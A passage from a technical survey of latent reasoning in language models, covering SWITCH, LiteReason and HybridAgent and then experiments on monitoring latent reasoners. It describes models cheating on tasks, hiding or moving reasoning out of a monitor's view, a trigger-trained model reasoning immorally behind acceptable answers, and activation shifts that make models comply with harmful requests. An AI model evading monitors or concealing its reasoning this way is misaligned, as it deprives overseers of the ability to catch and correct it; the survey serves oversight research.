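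The appendix gives a lower MATH-500 score, 72.6% with 1,919 visible tokens, for what the developers call the default configuration. They explain that 79.3% comes from their strongest run and 72.6% from a "representative" run for which they kept full logs. They don't say how many runs they made or how the two differed. In the logged run, 18.4% of responses reached the limit on output length before finishing. The limit ranged from 2,048 to 6,000 tokens across configurations. A higher limit in the strongest run could account for much of the gap, but the paper doesn't give that run's limit.

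This table follows the logged run on MATH-500. The fourth column is calculated from the others.

| Checkpoint | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a latent span | Accuracy without one | Problems with a latent span | Visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 66.7% | about 84% | 81% | 1,433 |
| Step 200 | 78.0% | 74.6% | about 85% | 67% | 1,609 |
| Step 600 | 75.0% | 66.1% | about 90% | 62% | 1,753 |
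| Step 800 | 72.6% | 67.8% | about 79% | 58% | 1,919 |

Accuracy peaked at step 200, then fell by 5.4 points as the responses grew longer. The developers nevertheless analyzed the model from step 800. By then, reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by 2.6 points, or 13 more correct answers on the 500 problems.

The developers claim a much larger gain on problems where the model used latent reasoning, 12.6 points, from 66.7% before reinforcement learning to 79.3% after it. This comparison seems to mix two runs and two measures. The 66.7% is the logged run's accuracy on problems with a latent span, while the headline table lists 79.3% as the strongest run's overall accuracy. Within the logged run, accuracy on problems with a span rose by 1.1 points.

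Reinforcement learning also cut the share of problems with a latent span from 81% to 58%. The developers conclude that the model learned to pick the problems where latent reasoning helps. But at every checkpoint in the table, accuracy was lower on problems with a span than on those without one. The model may open spans on harder problems, so these figures can't show whether the spans help. Testing that would require running the same problems with and without latent reasoning.

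The logged run with the brevity bonus shows how strongly a reward can affect where latent reasoning appears. Accuracy was 75.4% on problems with a span and about 61% on the rest, the reverse of the usual pattern. The bonus goes only to short, correct answers that used a span, so it favors opening spans on easy problems. Overall accuracy was 69.0%, and responses averaged 1,276 visible tokens.

After about 1,200 steps, the main logged run broke down. Every response contained a latent span, the average rose to about 13 spans per problem and the reward drifted downwards. The developers call this reward hacking, but that term normally describes a model that gets more reward without doing what its designers wanted, and here the reward fell. The latent-use term also gives no more reward for 13 spans than for one. The penalty for changing the model too much may have contributed, because SWITCH compares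 the model with its own most recent version instead of a fixed reference, which lets many small changes add up.

### Where the model opens a span

To test whether the model opens spans at particular places, the developers gave it solutions up to a chosen point and recorded the probability of the opening token. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the hidden state whether the next token opens a span. The probe's data had equal numbers of both cases, so guessing would be right half the time.

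| Measurement | Before reinforcement learning | After step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening probability at annotated positions | 0.847 | 0.480 |
| Opening probability one token earlier | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Opening probability at random positions | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Probe accuracy, last layer | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Probe accuracy, fourth layer from the end | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Probe accuracy, 24th layer from the end | 53.3% | 53.7% |

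The opening token was more than 200 times as likely at annotated positions as at random ones. The developers put the difference at about four orders of magnitude, but the average probabilities differ by between two and three. The probability was low even one token before the annotated position, so the model had learned the precise locations. After reinforcement learning, the model opened a span at about half of the annotated positions.

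These measurements show that the model learned the labels from Phase 1, but not that the labelled positions are good places for latent reasoning. Random positions are also an easy comparison, since most are ordinary continuations where the model is nearly certain of the next word. A harder test would use positions where the base model's uncertainty was just too low to qualify for a span.

The probe's results at earlier layers are more informative than its result at the last layer. The output head computes the opening token's score from the last layer's hidden state, so that state must contain the information for the model to write the token. Across the earlier layers, accuracy rises from near chance to about 67% at the twelfth layer from the end and 80% at the fourth from the end, which suggests that the model computes the decision gradually in the upper part of the network.

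A low opening probability is also a weak sign of error. When the model opened a span, the probability averaged 0.763 in correct responses and 0.669 in wrong ones.

### The exit is barely a decision

In principle, the model also chooses when to close spans, but in practice it closes them as soon as the software allows. The closing token's average probability was at least 0.99 at all four latent steps the developers measured, so the software forces the model to stay for at least four steps. Spans averaged four steps, and both results held for correct and wrong responses.

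The training loss probably explains this. It skips every prediction of a latent position, so within a span it scores only the last step, where the correct next token is the closing token. Training therefore never penalizes the model for predicting the closing token too soon. The trained version of LaTER has a loss term that penalizes this.

The developers conclude that the useful computation happens in a single transition on entry, while the forced minimum keeps the span open. Their evidence comes from decoding the hidden states into words. The closing token ranked first at every step, but at the first step of a trigonometry problem the next candidates included "inverse", "arc" and "angle".

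Another of their results, however, suggests that the steps after the first also matter. Without the forced minimum, the spans shrank to one step and accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 70.0% for a minimum of four. But the two scores come from different stages of the curriculum, so the difference may have nothing to do with the minimum. The developers also tried minimums of 2, 8 and 16 steps, but give no accuracy figures for them.

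### Replacing the latent state

To test whether the latent steps affect the answer, the developers replaced each latent input with a vector of zeros, replaced it with a random vector of the same norm (overall size), or skipped the latent steps as if the model had never opened the span. They focused on a diagnostic set of problems that the model normally solved using at least one latent span.

| Latent input | Diagnostic problems correct | All tested problems correct |
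|---|---|---|
| The model's own hidden state | 100% | – |
| Random vector of the same norm | 90.5% | 72% |
| Latent steps skipped | 81.0% | 70% |
| Zero vector | 33.3% | 42% |

The paper doesn't give the size of the diagnostic set. The smallest size that fits all the percentages is 21, with 19, 17 and 7 correct answers. The percentages for all tested problems fit a sample of 50, although the developers describe it as MATH-500. These two sizes are consistent, since at the rates in the logged run, 50 problems would include about 29 with a latent span, and the model would solve about 20 of those.

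With 21 problems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 70% to 99% for the random vector and 58% to 95% for skipping. The two results differ by only two problems, so they don't support the developers' argument that skipping is worse than adding noise. The drop to 33.3% with zeros is too large to attribute to chance.

When random vectors replaced the hidden state, 19 of 21 answers stayed correct, so the latent content seems to have mattered in at most a few of these problems. The developers conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state, but this result suggests the opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the original, so it keeps the original's size but almost none of its content. If the hidden state had carried an intermediate result that the model needed, the replacement should have ruined most of the answers.

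A simpler explanation for the collapse with zeros is that the model never receives an all-zero input in training, so the zeros may disrupt its later computation without removing anything it needed. Another possibility is that the useful computation happens at the opening token, which the random-vector test doesn't change. A better test would insert latent states from a different problem, which are normal inputs with the wrong content. The HybridAgent paper, described below, reports this test on its own system.

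### What a log shows and what an operator can set

The opening token marks exactly where latent reasoning begins. In TARPO's published transcript, by contrast, each latent step appears as an ordinary-looking token. An operator can also log the opening probability at every text step to find where the model nearly entered latent mode. The length of a span is uninformative because the forced minimum sets it.

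An operator could lower the opening token's score to make latent spans rarer, or forbid the token to get ordinary text. The developers didn't test either change. In the closest test, which skipped the latent steps, the model solved 70% of roughly 50 problems, compared with 72.6% for the normal model on all of MATH-500. If that held on a larger sample, an operator could keep the reasoning in text with little loss of accuracy. The operator can also change the minimum stay, but the earlier comparison doesn't reliably show how this affects accuracy.

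### LiteReason: a tag that sets the number of steps

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) describes LiteReason, in which the model also enters latent reasoning by writing something. LiteReason adds no special tokens to the vocabulary. The prompt describes a tag containing a number, which the model can write in ordinary text. When the software detects a tag with the number 4, for example, it runs four latent steps and then returns to text. The model therefore chooses how long to stay in latent reasoning when it enters, and makes no separate decision to exit.

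A small added network, the Reasoning Projector, turns each hidden state into the next latent input. To train it, Gurung and colleagues collected the model's successful reasoning, replaced 10% or 25% of the sentences with tags, and trained the projector to make the remaining sentences likely. Each tag contained a number, which was about a fifth of the length of the sentence the tag replaced and at most five. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on its text tokens, including the tags, without specifically rewarding tag use. They kept the projector fixed during GRPO and trained it further after each pass through the data.

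The model seldom used the tags at first. Their use rose sharply early in reinforcement learning and often declined by the end. Gurung and colleagues don't give exact rates, so it is unclear how much latent reasoning the finished models did.

The experiments test Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks about stories. In Flawed Fictions, the model decides whether a short story contains a plot hole. In Next Chapter Prediction, it plans the next chapter of a book. The score for this task measures how much the plan helps another model predict the real chapter, with a deduction if it also helps with a chapter from an unrelated book. The table gives each score, with the average number of steps, both text and latent, in brackets.

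| Method | Flawed Fictions | Next Chapter Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.3% (400) | 0.067 (832) |
| GRPO on text | 88.7% (115) | 0.666 (721) |
| LiteReason | 87.4% (34) | 0.478 (193) |

On Flawed Fictions, LiteReason was nearly as accurate as text reasoning and used less than a third of the steps. The test set has only about 62 stories, so the difference in accuracy amounts to less than one story. On the planning task, LiteReason achieved 69% of the improvement that GRPO on text did.

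Flawed Fictions may not need much reasoning of either kind. When Gurung and colleagues added a penalty for length, GRPO on text scored 91.9% with 17 steps and LiteReason scored 93.5% with six, which leaves room for little more than the answer. LiteReason is unusually simple for an operator to control, because the request for latent reasoning is part of the prompt. Without that request, LiteReason scored 89.7% on Flawed Fictions using 106 steps, so the request saved steps but didn't improve accuracy.

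### HybridAgent: latent reasoning between tool calls

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, apply the same idea to agents, models that use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. (They are a different group from the Zou and colleagues who developed the theory of Coconut's limits.) Their system, HybridAgent, appeared in October 2026. Like SWITCH, it enters latent mode by sampling a special token, and it always writes its tool calls as text. A small adapter converts each hidden state h into the next input:

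next input = h + W₂·σ(W₁·h)

Here W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. After every latent step, the software finds the token whose embedding is closest in direction to this vector, and ends the span if that token is the closing token. Unlike SWITCH, HybridAgent specifically trains the adapter to produce the closing token's embedding at the end of a span and the embeddings of ordinary tokens before it. The exit can therefore depend on the content of the reasoning, and HybridAgent needs no minimum stay.

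Zou and colleagues made their training data from written solutions. They used other language models to judge which steps should stay readable, and the base model's entropy as a second signal. Low-entropy steps became candidates for latent mode, while high-entropy steps stayed in text. SWITCH's labels do the reverse, so systems that learn when to switch differ in the same way as ThinkRouter and SwiReasoning.

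The agent is rewarded for correct answers, valid format and the use of several tools, but not for choosing latent or text steps. Even so, the latent share of the 14-billion-parameter agent's steps grew during reinforcement learning. In finished agents, latent steps made up 29% of steps at 4 billion parameters and 37% at 8 billion. SWITCH's latent use fell over its first 800 training steps, even though latent use was rewarded. This difference would make sense if latent reasoning works better where a model is confident, but the two systems also differ in their tasks and latent inputs, and neither group tried the opposite labels.

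The 8B agent scored 84.6% on MATH-500, compared with 82.0% for a text agent trained with GRPO and 82.8% for one trained with ARPO, a reinforcement-learning method designed for tool use. Its advantage was larger on tasks that require searching. On WebWalker, which tests finding information across linked web pages, it scored 42.5% and the ARPO agent scored 32.0%. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, it scored 43.7% and the ARPO agent scored 38.8%.

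HybridAgent also roughly halved the total number of steps at 8B, from about 2,300 to 1,100. Like TARPO, it saves steps by finishing sooner, and the saving varies by task. On mathematics problems, the 14B agent averaged 467 steps (284 text tokens and 183 latent steps), only 6% fewer than the text agent's 497 tokens.

Zou and colleagues tested the latent steps much more thoroughly than SWITCH's developers did, using all of MATH-500:

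| Change to the latent steps | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Prevent the agent from entering latent mode | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| End every span after one step | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Insert latent vectors from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Insert embeddings of random tokens | 41.2% | 44.6% |

Using vectors from another problem cut accuracy almost in half, so HybridAgent responds to the content of its latent steps. But this test also gives the agent misleading information. Preventing latent reasoning is a better test of how much the agent needs it, and this lowered accuracy by 4.2 points at 8B and 9.4 at 14B. Some of this loss may come from forcing the agent to work in a way it wasn't trained for, since the 14B text agent trained with GRPO scored 87.4%. Ending every latent span after one step lowered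 accuracy more than preventing entry, so an operator who wants less latent reasoning would do better to forbid the opening token than to cut spans short.

Replacing HybridAgent's latent vectors with their nearest tokens loses only one or two points, which suggests that its latent steps stay close to ordinary text. This follows from its training, in which the adapter learned to reproduce the embedding of the token originally at each position. An operator can therefore translate a latent span into approximate words, and could even feed those words back to the agent in place of the original vectors.

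## Experiments on monitoring models that reason in latent space

Most of the tests described so far measure whether latent steps help a model reach the right answer. An overseer also wants to know whether the model is misbehaving, and can look for signs of this in its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious cases, which people or software can block or review. Models that cheat on a task often write down what they are doing, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack".

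### Why models write their reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to reason in text. In ordinary generation, the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer only as a sampled token, so a chain of reasoning with more sequential steps than the layers can perform must pass through the text at some point. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but training could remove this tendency.

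Latent reasoning is another way for a model's reasoning to bypass the text, because each latent step gives the model one more pass through its layers without adding a readable token. In Coconut, all the reasoning can happen in latent steps, whereas in SWITCH nearly all the steps are still written.

Monitoring text reasoning can also miss harmful behavior. A model can write harmless-looking text while the relevant reasoning happens inside its layers, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. Future models might also disguise their reasoning if they know someone is monitoring it.

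### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the written reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4, only on hard problems that the tested model solved.

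A latent span mainly lowers coverage. In the pen problem from the Coconut section, the full text is "4×6=24; 24−5=19; 19×2=38". If a latent span replaces the middle step, the rest is still easy to read, but the reader has to work out where the 19 came from. When Emmons and colleagues deleted paragraphs or important steps from ordinary written reasoning, coverage also fell and legibility often stayed high. A fully trained Coconut model writes no reasoning at all, so its coverage would be 0.

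This loss would not be visible in some logs. Soft Thinking and TARPO record an ordinary-looking token at each latent step, so their logs could score well on both measures, but neither measure tests whether the text reflects the model's actual computation. It would be fairer to blank out the latent steps in a switching model's log before scoring it.

Five text-reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. More recent evidence shows that complete, readable reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its final answer didn't, so a monitor that read only the answer would have missed that influence. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor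 the answer acknowledged the hint. These figures may not apply to the newest closed models.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well monitors detect the same behaviour in text and latent reasoners. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint present and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

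The hint was always the correct answer. Wrong hints would have made detection too easy, because these models rarely arrive at a particular wrong answer by themselves, so a matching answer would almost always mean the model had used the hint.

All four models started from Llama 3.2 1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used six latent steps. SIM-CoT extends CODI with a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent step. At first, the latent models didn't benefit from the hints, and CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the question included the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four models to follow hints and saved versions that relied on hints at different rates.

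They compared several monitors:

- **Text monitors** were language models fine-tuned to detect reliance from the question and the model's output. For latent models, some also read words recovered from the latent steps, either by SIM-CoT's decoder or by a logit lens, which passes each vector through the output head and lists the likeliest tokens.
- **Activation probes** were small classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it produced the answer.
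- **A prompted monitor**, Qwen3-14B, judged the text reasoner's output without any training on examples.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the saved versions. The monitors were trained on GSM8K and ECQA (commonsense questions), then tested on new data from SVAMP (arithmetic) and SIQA (questions about social situations). The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the published scores on the new data and the published changes in score.

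| Model | What the monitor read | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Text reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Text reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
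| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder words and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

A simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint scored only 0.58 to 0.74 on GSM8K and 0.56 to 0.59 on ECQA. Its disadvantage grew as the models relied on hints more often, because more of their answers matched the hint.

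Written reasoning helped the monitor on GSM8K because it often contradicted the model's answer. In one example, the model's steps correctly led to 80, but it answered 60, the number in the hint. The last written step disagreed with the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it didn't. On ECQA, where many explanations can support the same answer, the figures were 26% and 7%. Replacing the reasoning in ECQA's reliance cases with reasoning from random questions created more contradictions and raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

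Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is text or latent. The four models' activation scores on GSM8K support this, differing by only about 0.01. But the probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53 on SIQA, close to guessing, so a probe that works on familiar questions can fail on new ones.

Monitors may also be able to score well on this test by judging how hard a question is, without detecting reliance on the hint. The versions that relied most on hints gave the hinted answer over 90% of the time, and the hint was always correct. Detecting reliance in those versions therefore mostly means predicting which questions the model would have got wrong without the hint, and harder questions are easier to predict this way. This could explain why monitors scored 0.87 on GSM8K for the model that wrote no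 reasoning.

Text can be monitored without labelled examples, an advantage that the trained monitors' scores don't show. The prompted monitor saw no labelled examples and scored 0.88 on GSM8K, although it managed only about 0.67 on ECQA. The trained text monitors and probes needed labelled examples of the behaviour from the model they were monitoring, which an overseer won't have for misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated.

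### A probe for hidden misaligned reasoning

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested probes on a latent reasoner trained to misbehave. The training data contained 12,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. One trigger in the prompt, [T], made the latent reasoning immoral. Another, [O], allowed the harmful result to appear in the output. With [T] alone, the model reasoned immorally but gave an acceptable answer.

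Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with [O] alone, two cases in which the model's outputs differ. The same probes then distinguished prompts with [T] alone from prompts with neither trigger with high accuracy, even though both kinds of prompt produced outputs that looked acceptable. The signal appeared in the early latent steps. These results suggest that an overseer could train a probe on visible misbehaviour and use it to find hidden misbehaviour.

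However, the trigger [T] was on only one side of each comparison, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the trigger instead of immoral reasoning. Misbehaviour that develops without a trigger might also be harder to find.

### Do the latent steps affect the answer?

Reading or probing latent steps is most useful if the model uses them. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use their reasoning by changing it and checking whether the answer changed. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either text reasoning or Coconut with five latent steps.

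One test swapped the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, then the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, Coconut | Answers changed, text | Answers changed, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
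| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Llama 2's 75.2% may be an error, because it equals Qwen2.5's score and is far above Llama 2's accuracy with Coconut. Overall, though, text from another question changed most answers, while latent vectors from another question changed few and hardly affected accuracy.

In another test, the researchers shifted the models' internal representations of harmful requests just enough for a probe to classify the requests as safe. A shift counted as successful if the model then complied. When they shifted only the text reasoning, the success rate was about 50% on Llama 3 and 58% on Llama 2, but about 12% on the other two models. When they shifted only the latent steps, it was 5% on Llama 3, 0% on Llama 2, and 10% and 0% on the other two.

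Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens are placeholders, but their tests support this only for tasks unlike those the models trained on. The models learned to use latent steps on logic puzzles about invented categories. These puzzles have little in common with MMLU questions or harmful requests, so the training may not have taught the models to use latent steps in these tests. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers had less to change in five vectors than in a whole written explanation.

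In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latent vectors are compressed and faithful versions of reasoning steps. They trained a linear map to predict a model's hidden states at the end of each written step from the matching latent vectors. Applying the map raised the average cosine similarity between the latent vectors and the hidden states, a measure of how closely their directions match, by 0.61. When they passed the latent vectors through the output head, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. These results show that the latent vectors contain information related to the written steps, but not that the model uses it. Some of the similarity could also arise because both sets of vectors come from the same question.

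Chang and colleagues' conclusions understate how closely their intervention results resemble those of Zhang and colleagues. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues argue that the latent transplants still moved the model towards the other problem's answer, citing a figure of 48.3%. If this is the share of cases in which that answer became more likely, it is close to chance.

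Steering had a larger effect. Adjusting an early latent vector in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1% of answers. Latent vectors can therefore influence the output, which matters to an operator who wants to control the model. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction, so the result doesn't show that latent vectors normally carry the reasoning. In separate tests on mathematics and commonsense benchmarks, several kinds of adjustment raised the accuracy of Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

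In both studies, most answers stayed the same when the latent content was wrong or missing. The results can't be compared exactly because the studies used different tasks, and Chang and colleagues don't name the model in their main account of the removal and transplant tests.

*The Weight of Silence* reports a similar pattern in chess experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model. Replacing the latent vectors with one fixed vector or with random noise had no detectable effect on how often the model played legal moves. Removing the latent vectors reduced legal play slightly. Replacing them with zeros cut legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it, probably because zeros were an unfamiliar input, as with SWITCH.

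Latent content does matter in some systems, such as HybridAgent, and earlier work reviewed by Ferreira and colleagues found that CODI's vectors can store intermediate results. Both systems tie their latent steps to written reasoning more directly than Coconut's curriculum does, which may explain why their results differ from Coconut's. Results from Coconut may not carry over to other models, so an overseer needs to run these tests on the model in use.

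Finding that latent steps have no effect on the answer isn't necessarily reassuring. The model must still compute its answer elsewhere, so reading the latent steps would reveal little about how it does so.

### Turning latent steps back into words

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, trained a model to translate its own latent steps. Their method, SELR, adds two losses. The first trains the model to produce the correct answer after latent reasoning. The second trains the same model to reproduce the written solution in the training data from its latent vectors alone, without seeing the question. Hiding the question forces the vectors to contain enough information for the translation.

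On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model using six latent steps scored 42.5% with SELR and 30.8% with Coconut. Text reasoning scored 64.1% and used more than 150 tokens per question. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model that takes images, and asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 1 how well the model's translated reasoning fitted its final answer. The version with the highest overall rating averaged 0.53 when its answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong.

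They take this difference as evidence that the translations are faithful, but it may be evidence that the translations are unfaithful. A faithful translation of mistaken reasoning should contain the mistake and lead to the wrong answer, so it should fit that answer well. SELR learned to reproduce the solutions in its training data, regardless of the model's own answer. If it translates mistaken reasoning into something closer to a standard solution, an overseer will find the translation least useful when the model has made a mistake, which is when the overseer needs it most.

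Stronger evidence of faithfulness would come from tests like these:

- **Predicting mistakes.** Someone who reads only the translation should be able to predict the model's answer, including when it is wrong.
- **Editing the vectors.** If researchers change a latent vector so that its translation reads "24" instead of "19", the answer should change to match.
- **Replacing the vectors.** If the translated words contain what the model used, feeding them back in place of the vectors should leave its answers mostly unchanged.

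HybridAgent comes closest to passing the last test, since replacing its latent vectors with the nearest tokens reduced its accuracy only slightly. But this doesn't prove that every replacement token was faithful, and none of the problems gave the agent a reason to hide anything.

A translation can also help a monitor even if it isn't fully faithful. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, logit-lens words raised the monitor's score for CODI on GSM8K from 0.81 to 0.89, because they often included numbers from the calculation, but they didn't help on ECQA. SIM-CoT's decoder, which learned to produce readable steps, did worse than the logit lens on GSM8K. On ECQA, it produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" for every latent step.

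### Tests on models that switch

The hint, trigger, steering and translation experiments all used models that reason in latent steps and then write an answer. The chess model was trained with a curriculum like Coconut's and did not learn to choose when to enter latent mode. SWITCH and HybridAgent do choose when to enter it, but the interventions on them measured accuracy, not whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour. Zou and colleagues call HybridAgent's latent mode directly interpretable because its vectors stay close to words, which is a reason to expect good monitoring but not a test of it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) concerns a different design, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly.

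There seems to be no published test of monitoring on a model that switches between text and latent reasoning, although a limited search could have missed one. Results from fully latent models can't substitute for such a test, because a switching model also affects which reasoning the monitor can read. For example, if training penalizes suspicious text, a learned router could earn more reward by moving the same reasoning into latent steps. The remaining text would look harmless, so a monitor that read only the text would report an improvement even though the reasoning hadn't changed.

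The hint experiment would be a practical place to start. Researchers could run a trained TARPO or SWITCH model on the same hinted questions with latent mode allowed and with it blocked. Suppose that, when the model relied on the hint, it acknowledged this in its text 60% of the time with latent mode blocked and 30% with it allowed. If the model relied on the hint about as often in both conditions, this would suggest that allowing latent mode kept evidence out of the text that the model would otherwise have written down.

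## What an overseer can see and change in each kind of decision

An overseer may want to know when and why a model used latent steps, and an operator may want to limit them or turn them off. The table compares the main systems on these points, along with HybridAgent, whose developers ran the clearest test of turning latent steps off. The first four answers in each row follow from the system's design, and only the last comes from experiments.

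| System | Does the log show a switch? | Can an overseer recompute the decision? | Is the reason known? | What limits or forbids latent steps? | Cost of forbidding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes, always in the same place | Yes, from the schedule | Yes, the designer chose it | Number of steps; zero forbids them | Lower accuracy on ProsQA |
| Soft Thinking | Only the exit | Yes, from entropy and the likeliest token | Yes for Cold Stop, no if the model ends its own thinking | Soft embeddings off | Disputed; studies found losses and gains |
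| LaTER, without training | If the software stores the step count | Yes, from entropy and the likeliest token | Yes for the entropy exit, no for a stop marker | Entropy threshold, or zero steps | Mixed; text won 9 of 21 comparisons and lost 9 |
| SwiReasoning | If the software stores the mode | Yes, from entropy | Yes, entropy rose or fell | Window, switch cap, or latent mode off | About 2 points, but a rerun found gains on two of three models |
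| ThinkRouter | If the software stores the mode | Yes, from the maximum probability | Yes, confidence crossed the threshold | Threshold; above 1 forbids them | 11 to 20 points in maths and science, with doubtful baselines |
| HRPO | There is no switch | The gate's values, from the token and weights | No | Gate fixed at 1 | Untested |
| TARPO | If the software stores the router's choices | The probability, but not a sampled choice | No | Router bias, or forced text | Untested |
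| SWITCH | Yes, a token marks it | The probability, but not a sampled choice | No | Opening token made unlikely or forbidden | About 3 points on roughly 50 problems |
| HybridAgent | Yes, a token marks it | The probability, but not a sampled choice | No | Opening token made unlikely or forbidden | 4.2 points at 8B, 9.4 at 14B |

### Recomputing a decision and explaining it

Coconut's schedule is the easiest to check. An overseer knows in advance that the model will take six latent steps after the question, so any other number indicates a software fault. Because the schedule is fixed, the overseer can't learn anything about the problem from when the model switches.

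An overseer who has stored the entropies can exactly repeat every decision made by an entropy rule. But the model produces those entropies, so training can change them. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* tracked the entropy of Llama 3.2 3B as it solved GSM8K problems. When the original model sampled its text, entropy rose steeply during a solution. After reinforcement learning on ordinary text, entropy was much lower, while training on soft embeddings roughly preserved the original pattern. A retrained model could therefore switch at different points under the same rule.

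Changes in entropy during training affect a fixed threshold more than SwiReasoning's relative rule. Suppose training halves every entropy. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, a step that fell from 0.8 to 0.4 would change from latent to text. SwiReasoning would compare 0.8 with a reference of, say, 0.6 before training and 0.4 with 0.3 afterwards, and would choose the same mode both times. An uneven change in entropy could still change when it switches. Reinforcement learning with the switching rule in place could also raise or lower entropy at particular points if that led to more correct answers. Both effects follow from the design, but there is no published test of either on a switching model.

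TARPO and SWITCH record a definite choice, but the reason for it lies in the trained weights. An overseer with the stored hidden state can recalculate the TARPO router's probability but can't tell what the router was responding to. SWITCH's entry point is unusually precise. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* reports that the opening token's probability averaged 0.48 at annotated positions and about two in a million one token later. These figures show where the model tends to enter latent mode but don't explain why.

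HRPO has no point where the model enters latent reasoning, so an overseer has no such decision to explain. Its gate values depend only on the token, so an overseer can't use them to learn anything about the problem being solved.

### A visible decision and readable content

An overseer can know exactly when a model switches to latent reasoning and still be unable to read that reasoning. In SWITCH, the clearest example, boundary tokens mark each latent span exactly, but the paper warns that the words decoded from the hidden states are not a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning. With Soft Thinking, by contrast, an operator can list the tokens in each mixture, but the transcript reads like ordinary text and doesn't mark the latent steps.

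Content can also be readable when the decision to switch is uninformative. In SELR, the self-translating system described in the previous section, Zhao and colleagues set the number of latent steps in advance. The boundary tokens therefore carry no information about the problem, and an overseer can learn only from the translation.

*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) also treats readability as a separate training goal. Its developers divide a written chain of reasoning into segments and train one latent token to stand for each. They then replace one segment with its latent token, leave the rest as text and train the model to write out the missing segment. In a harder version, they replace several segments at once. Longer segments put more reasoning into each latent token, which shortens the chain but presumably makes each segment harder to recover.

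The surrounding text may be enough to reconstruct a missing segment, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the latent token held it. Anyone who sees "4×6=24" and "19×2=38" can guess that the hidden step was "24−5=19". Hiding several segments removes some of these clues. A stricter test would swap in a latent token from another problem and check whether the reconstruction changed to match.

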